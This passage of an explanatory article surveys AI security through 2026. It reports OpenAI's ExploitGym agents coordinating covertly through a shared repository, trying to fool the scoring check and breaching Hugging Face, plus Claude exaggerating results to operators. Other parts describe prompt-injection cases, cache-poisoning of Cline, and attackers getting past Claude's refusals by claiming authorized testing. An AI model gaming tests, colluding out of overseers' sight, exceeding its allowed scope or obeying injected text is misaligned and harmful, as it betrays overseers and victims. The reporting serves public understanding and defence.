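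OpenAI took a similar approach in June with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the requests ChatGPT can send out. This makes data much harder to steal, but hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the setting because the restriction doesn't depend on a model's judgment. He also inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was meant for people at higher risk and made the product less useful.

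Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a source document could alter the text Microsoft's Copilot for Word was drafting and also copy themselves into it. The new document could then infect others, even without the original. Måløy gave Microsoft 90 days before publication and extended the period twice, to 144 days, according to En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). Microsoft's staff worked with Måløy on the problem, but at publication in July there was still no defense against the whole class of attack, Willison reported.

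### Attempts and losses

The broadest evidence on real attackers comes from Google, which in April 2026 published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Many of these initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Google then used Gemini to classify the intent of each passage, and people checked the results.

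Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away. One page lured AI systems into an endless stream of text. A few injections were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked like amateur experiments. Google found no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

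The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the number may still be small. The figure also counts attempts, whether or not any assistant obeyed them. On the other hand, the search left out most social media, would have missed unusual wording, and couldn't have detected an attack like ShadowLeak, which arrives by email.

By July, the security company Zscaler had found two more purposeful campaigns. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for a Python package. The site used text hidden from human visitors to instruct AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license with a card or cryptocurrency. The other site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and instructed AI systems to treat it as the real DeBank.

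Zscaler gave a test agent a way to pay, with no spending limit, and tried the first site on 26 models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models accepted the second site, a fake, as genuine, each under different conditions, but none did when they could also see the real site. Zscaler described these results as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them, since the tests ran in its own sandbox with no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested and may have come from earlier scams, so no agent is known to have paid outside the tests.

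Another security company, Unit 42, covers injections on live websites in *Fooling AI Agents*. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to carry out such injections.

The clearest successful attack was on Cline, a coding tool. Its developers used Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone could file on the code-hosting site GitHub, and let it run commands. Adnan Khan found that a report with a title written like an error message could make Claude install an attacker's package. The sorting job had no access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly job that did. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the old files, plant altered versions, and steal the keys when the nightly job loaded the altered files.

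Khan reported this privately, but Cline did not deal with it promptly. An anonymous attacker then published a tampered version of the tool that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. According to Willison's March 2026 account, the tampered version did nothing worse. The attacker could easily have installed something more harmful.

Account thieves did more direct harm with a much simpler method. In June, Willison described how hackers asked Meta's AI support bot to link high-profile Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and the bot complied. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers made their request openly. Meta's mistake was letting a chatbot hand over accounts.

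There was thus no famous disaster to point to, but Rehberger had warned in December 2025 against taking comfort from that. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how organizations get away with breaking safety rules until the violations seem normal. People have used the idea to help explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger argued that AI companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, see that it usually goes well, and drop human checks because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

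The argument fits Cline, whose developers let bug reports from anyone reach an agent that could run commands. It fits auto mode less well, because Anthropic had test results to justify removing approval prompts and evidence that people approved nearly anything. The argument is also hard to refute, since another year without a disaster can always be read as a sign of growing complacency. Willison's prediction that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster in 2026 is testable. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

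## 2023 to 2026: doubts about AI as a hacking tool

Ars Technica was more skeptical of claims that AI helps hackers break into systems than of claims about flaws in AI assistants. In April 2023 the website Home Security Heroes announced that an AI tool called PassGAN could crack 51% of common passwords in less than a minute. Goodin looked into the claim and called it "mostly hype".

### PassGAN

Websites usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that nobody can practically unscramble. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. According to *PassGAN* (Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues, 2017), conventional tools such as HashCat check billions of guesses per second. They start with lists of common passwords and add variations by rule, such as joining two words or replacing letters with digits. The paper introduces PassGAN, a neural network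 that learns from leaked passwords what people tend to choose and uses this to generate guesses.

Home Security Heroes ran PassGAN, an AI password cracker, on more than 15.6 million passwords. VPNOverview's *AI can crack 51% of passwords in less than a minute* reports that it cracked 11-digit numbers instantly, and seven-character passwords with letters, digits and symbols in under six minutes. Goodin objected that conventional tools do just as well or better. He drew on Jeremi Gosney, an engineer at Yahoo, according to Tom's Guide's *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds*.

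Arithmetic supports him. There are 100 billion possible 11-digit numbers, so a tool that makes 10 billion guesses per second can try them all in 10 seconds without any AI. Seven characters from a standard keyboard allow about 70 trillion combinations. Trying them all in six minutes takes roughly 190 billion guesses per second, and whether that is feasible depends on the hardware and the hashing method. Woźniak pointed out in *AI will compromise your cybersecurity posture* that the promoters stated neither the hardware nor the hashing method.

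*Humans are insecure password generators* argues that Ars Technica missed the point, because PassGAN's makers weren't trying to break into anyone's account. This is a reasonable defense of the 2017 research, but not of Home Security Heroes, which advertised how fast the tool could crack passwords.

### Anthropic's report on a spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

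The operators built a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for a security firm testing a client's defenses. Once a person entered a target, Claude mapped its network, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. A person then approved the attack. After breaking in, Claude tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data by its value to spies, and a person decided what to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

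Claude relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. It also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The objections

Ars Technica's story reported doubts from security specialists, which several other outlets repeated. The most quoted came from Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that he asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips".

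The question partly misreads the figure, which was Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, not of how often Claude did the work correctly. Anthropic's report also described plenty of hallucination. Tentler's request to see logs of the campaign, reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, was harder to answer.

Another objection was that only a few of the attacks succeeded. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* took the low number as evidence against a dangerous new capability. But even a few intrusions at large companies or government agencies could do serious harm, and nobody said how often a human team would have succeeded against the same targets. Some coverage instead overstated how many attacks succeeded. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*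 opens by reporting the 30 targets as 30 breaches.

People who hack legitimately, to test or study systems, reported more modest gains. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise used AI to sort alerts, analyze logs and reverse engineer programs, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Rudis thought it would speed up work for a tiny fraction of attackers without fundamentally changing how attacks work. Other researchers said that AI agents couldn't yet complete long sequences of steps without human help.

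Anthropic's own account partly explains the difference. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the program that directed Claude, and that people did it. The 80 to 90% figure excludes that effort because it covers only tactical work. Most legitimate users had presumably put less effort into making Claude carry out attacks. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

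The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organizations can look for on their own networks. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. That helped some defenders, but everyone else still could not check whether they were victims or whether the story was true. The Stack pointed out that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in a report on another group it suspected of using AI.

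Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so he also had a stake in the argument.

Goodin could compare PassGAN with rival tools in 2023, but in 2025 Ars Technica had no logs of the attacks Anthropic disclosed and could only ask specialists what they found plausible. The specialists were right that Anthropic had not proved how independently Claude worked. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had intervened or which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

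In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) listed the gaps in Anthropic's evidence but warned that it would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay as unreliable as critics found it. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science, in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, that even if the degree of autonomy had been overstated, there would still be cause for concern because ready-made AI tools had made spying easier.

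### Intrusions in 2026

Seven months later, researchers at OpenAnalysis published findings from the kind of logs Tentler had wanted, though from a different attacker. This attacker had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner found the files and gave them to the researchers.

The logs cover more than 1,000 sessions and document breaches of at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker typed vague orders such as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. When Claude refused, he usually said he was doing authorized testing or security research. Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Nothing in the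 logs confirms that he made any money.

The attacker was not an expert, and he once asked Claude to improve his resume, which gave his full name and LinkedIn profile. His case fairly directly answers Tentler, since an unskilled man got what he wanted from the same products everyone else uses. Thousands of honest testers truthfully give the same excuse that worked for him, so OpenAnalysis doubts that AI companies can reliably tell attackers from testers. It also argues that stricter refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to less restrictive models.

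Unit 42 found a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had done roughly that. He gave most of the work to a model from DeepSeek, which he ran through the Hermes agent and controlled by text message. He and the agent together tried to exploit more than 460 targets, but all the confirmed breaches came from his manual work. He stole data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 servers that used the programming tool Marimo.

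The agent's one recovered session, from May 2026, shows how far it got by itself:

1. It chose a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and downloaded public attack code. Of the 84 systems it found, it identified one as vulnerable, but the attack needed a setting that this system didn't have.
2. It gave up on Langflow, compared the number of systems running other products, and picked n8n, a tool for automating office work. A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 n8n systems in China.
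3. It sampled about 100 of these and checked the versions of roughly 40. Three were vulnerable, but the attack required a form that anyone could open, and the forms it found there required a login.
4. It scanned more than 50 other systems without finding an open form.

Unit 42 described this as a working "end-to-end" capability, which is generous because the agent never broke in. The agent did recover from a failure and choose a new flaw and new targets without further orders, which is part of what the skeptics had doubted. It also exposed the operation when the hacker told it to start a file server, by sharing his entire home directory with the internet, including his target lists and passwords for AI services.

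Another attack that Unit 42 described did succeed. After the initial break-in, AI agents mapped the victim's network, copied source code and took the master keys to its cloud AI systems. The attacker needed no previously unknown flaw or exceptional skill, and had an agent leave the victim an 80-page security audit listing dozens of the weaknesses exploited in the attack.

### The Hugging Face break-in

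The strongest evidence against the doubts came from an accident. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

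OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents downloaded software from a shared repository. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of others in the repository and used it as a message board by creating folders with messages in their names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over several days.

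Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without hacking the target. They didn't just submit the flags, because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't included such a check. The agents spent days on ways to fool the check they expected, and on July 11 their search for information about the scoring led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 700 agents took part. OpenAI at first said its models were after the test's solutions, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

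METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They had some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The exact numbers are therefore less certain than the main events, which the victim, Hugging Face, confirmed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site.

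Here the agents carried out a long attack on a real company without a person choosing the target or approving the steps. A criminal might not have been able to do the same that summer, because few criminals could run agents on this scale, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But publicly available models were catching up. In October, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) described hackers who were turning into "AI agent babysitters".

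### New flaws and ordinary defenses

Most of these attacks used methods that defenders already knew. Tim Mitchell of Sophos, speaking to TechRadar, said of Anthropic's 2025 report that defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to respond. Almost a year later, Sabin (2026) argued in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents can overwhelm defenses just by speeding up techniques people already use.

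AI can also find flaws that nobody knew about. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs in its Firefox browser and fixed them in version 148. With an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, it found 271 more, which it fixed in version 150 in April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 an extraordinary number.

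The count of 271 probably includes many minor bugs. Mozilla's official advisory for version 150 lists a little over 40 entries and credits only three to Claude, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 bugs. But few such researchers exist, and Mozilla's existing methods had left the bugs in place. Mythos therefore passes a test similar to the one Goodin applied to PassGAN, which failed because older tools did the same job at least as well.

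Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that finds its own bugs first can fix them before anyone attacks. But attackers can search with similar models, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

Woźniak argues that sound engineering, regular updates, backups and training are the remedy whether an attacker uses an AI or a simple script. If a system has nothing to exploit, he writes, no amount of automation will change that. Firefox's 271 bugs suggest that few systems reach that state. Still, some ordinary controls work even when a flaw remains. For example, the DeepSeek agent failed against vulnerable n8n systems because their forms required a login.

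Many organizations lack such basics. The Stack quoted the security specialist Daniel Card complaining that most can't patch the servers they know about or stop their staff from choosing bad passwords, and that attackers already beat them with simple scripts. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, using AI for much of the detection and analysis. Companies without that ability have less and less time to react. In November 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reported that hackers with widely available AI tools were breaching corporate networks within hours.
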